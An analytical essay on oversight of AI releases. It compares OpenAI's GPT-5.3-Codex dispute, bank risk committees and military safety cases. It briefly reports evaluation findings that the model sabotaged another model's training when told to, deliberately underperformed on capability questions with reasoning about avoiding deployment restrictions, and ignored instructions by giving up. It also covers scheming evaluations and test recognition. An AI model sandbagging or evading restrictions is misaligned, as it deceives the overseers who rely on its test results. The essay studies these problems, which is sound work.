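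In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and Karnofsky expects this to make it easier to be honest about risk. He is probably right that people will report a finding more readily if the consequences for them are less serious. But the prospect of having to pause also gave the company a reason to prepare. Karnofsky's answer is to set ambitious but achievable goals. He thinks Anthropic made its models much harder to misuse than it would have without the framework, because staff across the company knew it had publicly promised to.

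### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Sometimes a company agrees that its model has crossed a threshold but disputes which safeguards the threshold requires. This happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous ability until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

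The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports three kinds of test, covering hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI noted that good results on these tests do not prove that a model can attack well-defended systems, but it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out.

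The disagreement is about misalignment safeguards, which protect against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their work. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, argued that the High rating required these safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

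OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that it had used the system card to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the framework, supports Calvin a little, because it lists misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cyber ability, for large-scale use inside the company, and doesn't mention autonomy as a further condition there. But it also includes the word "probably", which gives OpenAI's claim of ambiguity a little support.

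The test results don't settle whether the model had long-range autonomy either. OpenAI writes in the system card that the model's performance on the simulated networks suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, it was the first model that could reliably keep control of a machine over an unstable connection. But it completed none of the long, multi-stage attacks in a separate set from the security company Irregular. In Irregular's tests, it also often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions.

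OpenAI used two different standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cyber ability because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it concluded that the model fell short of High, although it told Nolan that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The model's autonomy may really have been limited, but if OpenAI had applied the more cautious cyber standard to autonomy too, it might well have had to add the safeguards.

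The timing raises a similar problem, even if OpenAI's reading of its framework is correct. OpenAI explained that reading in the document that accompanied the release, when it already had a finished model that would have needed more safeguards under the other reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. That would have taken little effort and let outsiders judge the rule before anyone knew which reading suited the company.

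The missing safeguards might have mattered because the cyber safeguards that OpenAI lists for the launch are mainly designed to stop people from misusing the model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting suspicious accounts. Apollo Research tested what the model itself might do. When told to sabotage another model's training, it scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely acted deceptively without such instructions, but it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its abilities in fields such as biology. In some cases its reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

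Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model, is a particular problem for thresholds because it can keep the model below the trigger without the company deciding to avoid a review. In its biology tests, OpenAI guards against models that refuse to answer by counting a refusal as a success when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, but this doesn't help when a model gives a wrong answer on purpose.

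No public authority had settled the dispute when Nolan reported on it. A new California law requires large AI companies to follow their own frameworks, with fines that could reach millions of dollars, but the state's Attorney General would not say whether the office was investigating. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats the case as a company evading its rules. The public evidence doesn't establish that, because it fits an honest disagreement about a badly written clause equally well.

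A few months later, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale use of models inside the company. Outsiders have particular trouble checking this because they can test a released model but can't watch how OpenAI's staff use one.

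OpenAI says it monitors all uses of its later model Astra as an agent, including during training and testing, for risky actions and misalignment. If the monitoring covers every such use, the company no longer has to decide whether Astra is autonomous enough to need it, and gains nothing by deciding that it isn't. An auditor could also check this coverage more easily than a judgement about autonomy, by picking sessions at random and asking for their monitoring records.

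## How reviewers lose the power to say no: corporate risk committees and AI company safety boards

When outsiders questioned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that its Safety Advisory Group, among other internal experts, had confirmed its view of the model. That confirmation carries more weight if the group could have said no without being overruled. AI companies publish little about how such groups work. Banks, however, have had internal risk reviewers for decades, and investigators can read those reviewers' emails and minutes after a large failure.

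### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

A bank's board of directors oversees its managers, and the board's risk committee checks whether the bank stays within its risk limits. The chief risk officer, a senior manager, runs the daily measurement of risk and should object when the bank takes too much. American rules require large banks to have both a risk committee and a chief risk officer. Internal auditors check whether everyone else's controls work.

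Reviewers depend on others for information, often on the managers they oversee. They need it before a deal closes, with enough time to understand it. They also need some independence, because an officer whose pay and promotion depend on the trading desk will find it hard to reject the desk's deals.

Finally, a reviewer's refusal has to stay in force. Managers may have good reasons to overrule a risk officer, but if they do it openly, the directors can ask why. It is more dangerous when managers leave the rule in place but raise the limit or change how the bank measures the risk.

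### How Silicon Valley Bank met its limit on paper

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank had put their money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. It had limits on this risk but had breached them on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's report on the failure.

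The limits applied to the economic value of equity, which is the present value of what the bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. The bank recalculates this figure for a sudden rise in interest rates. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of assets that lose 4% of their value, or $8 billion, when rates rise by one percentage point. It owes depositors $180 billion. If it assumes that they will leave their money at low interest for about two years, the present value of that debt falls by about 2%, or $3.6 billion. The bank loses $4.4 billion overall, which is 22% of its $20 billion of equity.

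Now suppose the bank instead assumes that depositors will stay for three and a half years. The debt falls by $6.3 billion, and the loss shrinks to $1.7 billion, or 8.5%. If the limit is 15%, the bank has gone from breaking it to meeting it without selling any bonds.

These figures are invented, but Silicon Valley Bank made the same kind of change in April 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* describes the new assumption as poorly supported. Many of the deposits were recent, so the bank had little history to base it on, and rising rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. The change brought only temporary relief from the breaches. Meanwhile, the bank was removing the hedges that would have protected its income if rates kept rising, and it had removed all of them by July.

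The chief risk officer left in the same month as the change. Supervisors and the bank had both concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of that size; she was not forced out for objecting. The post stayed empty until December, and a committee of senior risk officers, many of them new to the bank, stood in. Banking Dive reported that the board's risk committee met 18 times that year, up from seven in 2021.

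The vacancy probably mattered less than it seems, because the bank had been breaking the limit for years while it had a chief risk officer. The risk committee heard about the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did, since the board's own statement of acceptable risk covered only a short-term measure of income. Internal auditors had reported faults in the interest rate models from December 2020 but "did not have the internal stature to drive remediation". Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on any measure of risk.

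### How Credit Suisse tolerated a breach for months

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in March 2021 when Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, could not pay what it owed. Archegos had used the bank's financing to make huge bets on a few companies' shares. To protect itself, the bank could demand margin, money a client hands over to cover possible losses.

Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) describes two limits on this client. A $20 million limit applied to the bank's estimated exposure if Archegos defaulted, and a $250 million limit applied to the bank's potential loss in a market crash. By July 2020 that potential loss had reached $828 million.

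| Date | What the risk staff knew | What the bank did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Estimated exposure was nearly $530 million | Agreed to replace the "Severe Equity Crash" test with a milder "Bad Week" |
| September 2020 | Archegos was at nearly twice the crash limit even on the milder test | Discussed the client at a new oversight committee, which set no deadline |
| Early 2021 | Archegos deserved a lower credit rating | Raised the two limits to $50 million and $500 million |
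| 8 March 2021 | Archegos's positions were worth $20 billion, four times those of the next client in the same business | Decided to seek a new margin system within weeks or, failing that, another $250 million |
| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos was ignoring the proposal for the new system | Paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin above the required amount |

Some staff did object. The analyst responsible for Archegos complained that the people he trusted "to have a backbone" had left the business's own risk unit. A former salesman who had handled the Archegos account now ran the unit. In February 2021 the independent risk department suggested asking Archegos for another $1 billion. The business side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business", and eventually got $500 million, mostly by reclassifying money the bank already held.

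That same month, software engineers calculated that the bank's existing rules for another part of Archegos's portfolio would require an extra $3 billion. The head of the unit asked for more lenient rules, which would require about $1.3 billion. The investigators found no evidence that he told the risk department about the larger figure.

The one good reason to doubt the numbers was that the bank had changed how it calculated exposure in January 2020, and staff no longer trusted the results. But the crash test, a separate measure, also showed a serious breach. Credit Suisse therefore had the information and a contractual right to demand more margin on three days' notice, but nobody senior was willing to risk losing the client.

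The chief executive of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March, two days before the default. A committee of Credit Suisse's directors commissioned the report on Archegos, so the finding that nobody had told the board is convenient for them. However, outside lawyers conducted the investigation, interviewed people more than 80 times, and harshly criticised the bank's managers. Credit Suisse later set strict deadlines for correcting breaches.

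### How Lehman Brothers kept good minutes

Lehman's finance and risk committee met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007, according to Wood, in *An oversight oversight*. The surviving minutes are consistent with this. On 30 January 2007 the committee approved the minutes of its meeting the previous September (Lehman Brothers, *Minutes of the Finance and Risk Committee*, 2007). On 11 September it approved the January minutes (Lehman Brothers, *Minutes of the Finance and Risk Committee Meeting*, 2007), so it apparently had not met for more than seven months. In that time the American mortgage market began to collapse, and in May Lehman committed itself to Archstone, a property company that was its largest single investment.

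Anton Valukas, who investigated Lehman's bankruptcy for the court, described that deal in testimony published by the House Financial Services Committee (2010). Lehman had told its regulator that its limit on total risk "could not be exceeded under any circumstances", but its managers did not keep to that limit. Courthouse News reported Valukas as saying that when the firm kept exceeding its limits, it raised them.

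Nothing in the September minutes suggests this. The finance chief told the directors that risk had grown but remained within the limit, and that the stress tests had forecast larger losses than the firm suffered. The directors asked about mortgages, hedge funds and fair values, then met without the managers. The meeting looks diligent on paper, but a director who hears only that risk is within the limit won't know whether the firm has cut the risk or raised the limit.

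The number of meetings is a poor guide to a risk committee's power. Lehman's committee met too rarely to follow events, but Silicon Valley Bank's committee met 18 times in the bank's last full year, and that bank failed too.

### Whether strong risk officers make banks safer

To learn whether risk officers usually help, researchers need to compare many banks, including those that survived, because three failures are too few to tell. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli compared more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies.

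They gave each bank a yearly score for the strength of its risk function. The score was higher if the bank had a chief risk officer who was one of its top executives, if that officer was among its five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. It also depended on whether directors on the risk committee had banking experience and how often the committee met.

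Banks with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it, and their shares lost less on the worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here. A cautious bank may both take fewer risks and pay its risk officer well, in which case comparing banks will overstate how much the officer reduces risk. If a bank instead hires a powerful risk officer because its business is dangerous, the comparison will understate the officer's effect.

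Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences in character between banks but doesn't separate the effects of changes that happen together. A new chief executive might promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, even though the sale didn't depend on the promotion. The study is good evidence that strong risk functions and safer banks go together, but weaker evidence that appointing a risk officer will make a given bank safer.

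The pay measure is probably the most useful part of the score. A bank can easily add meetings, but it is unlikely to pay someone nearly as much as the chief executive and then ignore them.

### What the law expects of directors

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty to oversee the company's main risks. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors who make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting these risks, or who set one up but knowingly ignore it, though for years almost none of them won.

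That changed somewhat with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers had received several warnings about contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report such problems. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It held that obeying the regulations did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor food safety, on which an ice cream company depends.

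In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. The court allowed the main claim to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. In both cases the judges decided whether the allegations, if true, could support a lawsuit, so neither decision established what the directors did.

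The duty gives boards a strong reason to create a channel for bad news, but less reason to act on ordinary business risks, because Delaware courts have refused to hold directors liable merely for misjudging a market. It may also encourage paperwork, since shareholders use board minutes as evidence, and minutes like Lehman's would help directors defend themselves. Boeing's board set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, but five years later a worker in South Carolina still had to report that colleagues were recording tests they had not performed.

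### When software takes over the review

A company can also weaken its reviewers by sending them fewer cases. In May 2025 NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its privacy and social risk reviews. Meta has conducted such reviews since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, and human reviewers had generally needed to approve changes to products such as Instagram before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of conditions to meet before launch.

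Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that people would still examine new and complex issues. NPR's documents suggested that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's plan could be a sensible simplification, since thousands of minor changes may not need a meeting and reviewers would have more time for the serious ones. But if the product team's own answers determine whether a change is low-risk, the team controls whether it gets a fuller review, much as an American agency does when it judges whether its road will harm a wetland. A human reviewer can also doubt the answers on a questionnaire, call a colleague or take a concern to a director. Software will do these things only if someone has designed it to, and the audits would have to look for risks that the teams left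 out of their answers.

### Who can stop an AI release

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve companies' published frameworks partly on whether they include the kinds of reviewers that banks have. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic scored above 25%. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit, and the highest score was Microsoft's 50%.

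The scores cover only what companies have written down. Amazon, like other large companies, has internal auditors, but its safety framework earned no credit for them because it gave them no role in AI risk. A high score can mislead just as easily. For most of the last few years before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank had a chief risk officer, a risk committee and an audit department, and it would have done well on a test of whether these existed.

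A more useful question is who makes the final decision and who can reverse it. Four companies gave these answers in the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Anthropic (before February 2026) | Staff and outside experts, when asked | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and a separate trust receive the reports |
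| Google DeepMind | Not named | An "appropriate governance function" | Not named |
| Naver | A risk management working group | The board or its risk committee | Not named |

OpenAI's framework describes the advisory group in detail. The group scored 90% as an advisory body but only 50% for its ability to challenge managers, because leadership can overrule it or decide without it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing leadership's power to overrule the group.

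OpenAI could fairly answer that someone has to make the final decision, and that a chief executive is easier to hold responsible than a panel of experts. Banks work this way too. If leadership couldn't override the group, managers would also care more about who was appointed to it, and might choose more agreeable members. Executives could keep the final decision but be required to report every override to the board, with reasons.

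OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee is the stronger check. The chief executive, Sam Altman, left it in September 2024. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the board of the for-profit company but can observe its meetings. These terms give the committee formal independence and real power, but it still relies on the company for information, as Lehman's directors did.

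OpenAI's board has also failed before to enforce a decision that it had the formal power to make. In November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, he returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. This showed how hard it is for a board to enforce a decision that employees and investors reject, although the dispute was not about a particular safety review.

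Anthropic came closest to having a chief risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve decisions to train or release models and made the final decision with the chief executive. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer was meant to make these decisions or check other people's. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan is hard to ignore because he is a founder, but he also helps build the models he has to judge. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, received the reports before a release but had no vote on the release.

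Google DeepMind has become harder to assess. An earlier version of its framework named three internal councils, but the next version replaced their names with the vaguer phrase in the table. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives.

The best evidence of a reviewer's authority would be a refusal that managers did not want and had to accept. No such case is on public record at any of these companies. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that his committee could ask for a delay, but he would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings are confidential. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws without human guidance. This shows that the company will hold a model back, but its executives may have wanted the restriction themselves,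 so it isn't evidence that a reviewer could have forced one.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to approve major releases. In 2024 a former OpenAI employee told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without waiting for the board. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run the tests without the board's review.

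Companies could settle much of this without revealing anything about a model by publishing, each year, how many times reviewers asked for a delay or a further safeguard and how many times leadership overruled them. They would need to publish both numbers, because leadership may have overruled few objections only because reviewers raised few.

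## How safety cases come to argue for a conclusion already reached

Even a reviewer who can stop a project usually has to judge it from a document that somebody else wrote. The organisation that wants approval writes the safety case, and its aim is to show that the system is safe. The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod took about four years to produce, and it missed the fire risk that destroyed one of the aircraft the year after it was finished.

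### What goes into a safety case

A safety case contains a claim, evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also states what the claim covers and what the writers have assumed. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses the example of an insulin pump.

- The claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- The context defines the terms. "Routine use" means use as the treatment guidelines describe, and "adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
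- The argument goes through the hazards one by one. The pump's hazard log lists three: blood sugar that falls too low, blood sugar that rises too high, and infection.
- The evidence has to support the claim about each hazard. For low blood sugar, it might include tests in which the pump stopped before giving an overdose.
- One assumption is that the log is complete.

The argument depends on the designers having listed every hazard. If they forgot that the pump could give a patient an electric shock, the argument would look just as complete, because every hazard on the list would still have its evidence.

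British offshore oil companies had to start writing safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them, and the regulations took effect in May 1993, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Older British safety rules had mostly told firms which precautions to take. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* explains that regulators wrote such rules after accidents and could not keep up with new technology. Oil platforms also differ so much that a single rulebook would fit many of them badly.

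Cullen therefore made each operator responsible for identifying its own dangers. He described the safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". An operator trying to understand its own platform should look for evidence of danger, but it also needs to satisfy a regulator to get permission to operate, which gives it a reason to leave that evidence out.

### Nimrod: four years of work on the wrong conclusion

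On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded within minutes, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and seeped into a bay that contained a very hot air duct. The danger had built up over twenty years, as the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it for a cooling system in about 1979 and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

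The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the government. The executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), calls the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case between 2001 and 2004. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

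The case contained basic factual errors about the bay where the fire started, which the Military Aviation Authority's manual sets out.

| Statement in the safety case | Actual state of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the bay | The bay had no such system |
| Crews used the hot-air duct only to start the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
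| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The leak estimate was far too low. If it referred to a whole aircraft, more than 3,400 Nimrods would have had to fly day and night to produce 30 leaks a year. The error is smaller if it referred to a single coupling, but the Military Aviation Authority considers the figure far too optimistic even then.

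Any mechanic who worked on the aircraft could have corrected some of these errors. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, helped write the case, and very few people there knew it existed.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of them, Hazard H73, was the risk of a fire caused by the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. The ministry's team could have found out by reading the reports carefully, but it didn't. It later rated the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis that Haddon-Cave found plainly inadequate, and marked H73 "Tolerable".

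QinetiQ should have caught this, but it sent a poorly briefed representative to the crucial meeting, asked no searching questions and approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place during "a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

Because the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", they thought the safety case only recorded what they already knew. People who think that way see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork, to be closed by finding suitable words. In November 2004 the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call", but the ministry completed the safety case the next year with the fatal risk still in it.

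In a speech, Haddon-Cave put the cost of the Nimrod safety case at "several hundred thousand pounds", which is consistent with the £400,000 given in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He also said that the ministry had outsourced the case entirely to the manufacturer, BAE. That is a little unfair to BAE, because the ministry's team called the fatal hazard tolerable.

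He also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash. It would very probably have identified the danger, because the duct was already on the list of hazards and the leaks were on record. The loss was avoidable, but a better document alone might not have prevented it. Somebody would still have had to pay for changes or restrict the aircraft's flights, at a time when the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years.

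### Twelve ways to finish the document without the analysis

Haddon-Cave found twelve common faults in military safety cases. Each makes it easier to complete the document without learning much about the aircraft.

| Fault | How paperwork replaces analysis |
|---|---|
| Excessive length | Nobody has time to check the reasoning, so managers approve reports they haven't read |
| Obscure language | Crews and mechanics can't spot a false statement |
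| Equal attention to all hazards | Writers work evenly through a list, and a possible explosion gets no more thought than a minor fault |
| "Archaeology" | Writers collect design documents from decades ago instead of examining the aircraft |
| Routine outsourcing | Consultants who may never have seen the aircraft are selling a report, so they concentrate on the report |
| Too little input from operators | Writers describe the official procedure, and nobody tells them that crews do something else |
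| Disproportionate cost | Staff spend money and time documenting small risks that they could have spent on large ones |
| Neglect of ageing | Writers assess the aircraft as designed and leave out wear and corrosion |
| Writing only to comply | Writers stop when every required heading has some text under it |
| Audits of the process | Auditors confirm that each step took place but don't ask whether the conclusion is right |
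| Self-fulfilling arguments | Writers look for reasons why the aircraft is safe and stop when they have enough |
| Neglect after approval | Nobody compares the case with later leaks, repairs or changes in use |

Some of these faults reinforce each other. A consultant who has never seen the aircraft has to work from old documents, and a long report full of them puts off the mechanics who could correct it. The complete Nimrod case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE site.

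The same faults occurred outside the armed forces. Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases some years earlier, when he investigated the Ladbroke Grove train crash. One former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Diagrams can make matters worse. Many safety cases use Goal Structuring Notation, which Kelly (2003) presented as a way to make safety arguments clearer. It shows the main claim in a box at the top, with lines down to smaller claims and then to evidence. Kelly later warned that people could be dazzled by such pictures, and Haddon-Cave saw some that were yards long. A diagram shows where a claim has no evidence under it, but not whether the evidence is any good.

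Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", to remind people to manage risk and not assume safety. He recommended that the regulator and the armed services write them in-house, give a major role to the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and keep the documents short and easy to understand. The government accepted nearly all his recommendations and set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 as an independent regulator.

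The new name did not last, as the title of the Authority's manual shows. The Authority writes that safety cases are still "all too often" a store of evidence with nothing to connect it to the main claim. In 2016, ten years after the crash, a study proposed further reforms, which the Authority accepted. An independent regulator was probably an improvement, but the old habits persisted even after a disaster and a highly critical inquiry.

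### Leveson's criticism and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the format of safety cases is the problem. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who set out to argue for a conclusion tend to notice the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. The tendency is stronger if they start when the design is complete, because fixing a serious problem would then require an expensive redesign.

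Leveson would rather find hazards early and design them out. According to Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she told a workshop that anyone who uses hazard analysis to prove a system safe is using it wrongly. *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014) is a mailing-list post signed "Nancy" and apparently hers. In it she preferred, until there are better ways to show that a design will meet its safety goals, rules that require engineers to do specific tasks such as hazard analysis.

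Her paper came out while Americans were debating whether to adopt safety cases offshore after the 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. It attracted attention because she wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson reviewed the paper under the same title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and objected that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her claim. He also thought she relied too much on Nimrod, which he considered a badly flawed version of the method.

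Wilkinson had worked on the British offshore regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator, so he knew the subject well but was not neutral. He is right that the burden of proof on accident rates was on Leveson. However, the British figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations took effect, so they can't show that safety cases lowered the rate either.

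He largely conceded the point about confirmation bias, but replied that British and Australian regulators challenge each case rigorously and that Leveson had paid too little attention to their role. He also noted that detailed rules have a similar weakness, because they imply that a company will be safe if it follows them.

So the two disagree mainly about whether outsiders can correct the bias. As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the systems companies submit are safe, and that every safe system gets a favourable safety case. If 95% of the unsafe systems get one too, reading a favourable case should raise a regulator's confidence that the system is safe only from 90% to about 90.5%. If challengers stop nine out of ten unsafe systems from getting one, the same case should raise it to almost 99%. A favourable safety case is therefore good evidence only if its writers would have failed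 to produce one for a dangerous system.

QinetiQ's job was to challenge the Nimrod safety case, but it signed without reading the reports. That supports Leveson, though it doesn't refute Wilkinson, because QinetiQ didn't actually challenge the case. Wilkinson's remedy requires regulators with enough time and expertise to argue with the engineers, and many fields don't have such regulators.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

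Nobody knows how much good safety cases do. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) found very little research on whether the method works, even though all three are at the University of York, where much of the method was developed. Most of the supporting evidence comes from interviews and accounts of successful projects. The three researchers reject some criticisms, including the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously.

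Major accidents are too rare to compare easily, so researchers study warning signs instead. Acheampong and colleagues studied oil and gas leaks on British offshore installations, which can cause fires and explosions. They found a statistically significant fall in leaks between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for factors such as the installation's age, type and water depth. This is encouraging, but the period starts two years after the regulations took effect. Better equipment or stricter inspection might also have produced the fall, and the researchers credit the commitment of the companies and the regulator.

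A 2003 British literature review, which Wilkinson quotes, concluded that the regulations had improved the way companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. If the benefit comes from that first examination, it should be largest for the first honest safety case and much smaller for later copies. Habli and colleagues would also compare safety cases with other uses of the same money, which seems the right test.

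### Two kinds of argument about AI models

An AI company can argue that a model is safe enough to release because the model cannot do serious harm or because safeguards will prevent that harm.

An inability argument rests on tests of what the model can do. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers made such an argument about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. They built five tests of whether a model can get around oversight and eleven of whether it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't cause severe harm by scheming. None of the models they tested did well enough to cause concern.

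A developer making a safeguards argument accepts that the model may be capable of harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes an imaginary company that asks testers to get past its protections and measures how much effort this takes. The company then estimates how many people with bad intentions would give up, and how much risk remains.

An inability argument fails if the testers didn't bring out everything the model can do, or if the model deliberately did badly. It also doesn't last long, because each new model is likely to be more capable. A safeguards argument can fail suddenly if somebody publishes a way around the filters, so the company has to keep testing the safeguards after the release.

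When Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it moved from an inability argument (the model can't cause serious harm) to a safeguards argument (protections keep the risk acceptably low). For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI used a safeguards argument for hacking misuse and an inability argument for autonomy. Neither company called this a full safety case. Anthropic's later Risk Reports, which argue for an overall level of risk, come closer to one.

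Some of the faults Haddon-Cave identified are already visible at AI developers. Karnofsky described the kind of pressure at Anthropic that leads people to write self-fulfilling arguments, and OpenAI explained its autonomy rule late, as Leveson warned can happen. An AI developer can cite its previous model, though not a record as long as thirty years of safe flying, and it may be tempted to reuse that model's safety argument with new test scores.

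Haddon-Cave wanted the armed services to write their own safety cases instead of outsourcing them, because their crews would be on board. That would not help with AI companies, because a company that writes its case in-house is the manufacturer and so is in BAE's position rather than the air crew's.

### How to make a case harder to believe

One defence is to pay somebody to argue against the safety case. Haddon-Cave, who thought the ministry had rewarded conformity, praised "Mr Awkward at the back of the room" in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013). A company can't count on having such a person, so it needs to give a separate team the job, access to the raw evidence and enough time.

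Hawkins describes two kinds of challenge this team should look for. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a record of a leak that the case describes as improbable. An undercutting challenge shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. For an AI model, a successful attack on the filters would be a rebuttal. Finding that the model recognised its tests would undercut an inability argument, because its low scores would no longer show what it can do.

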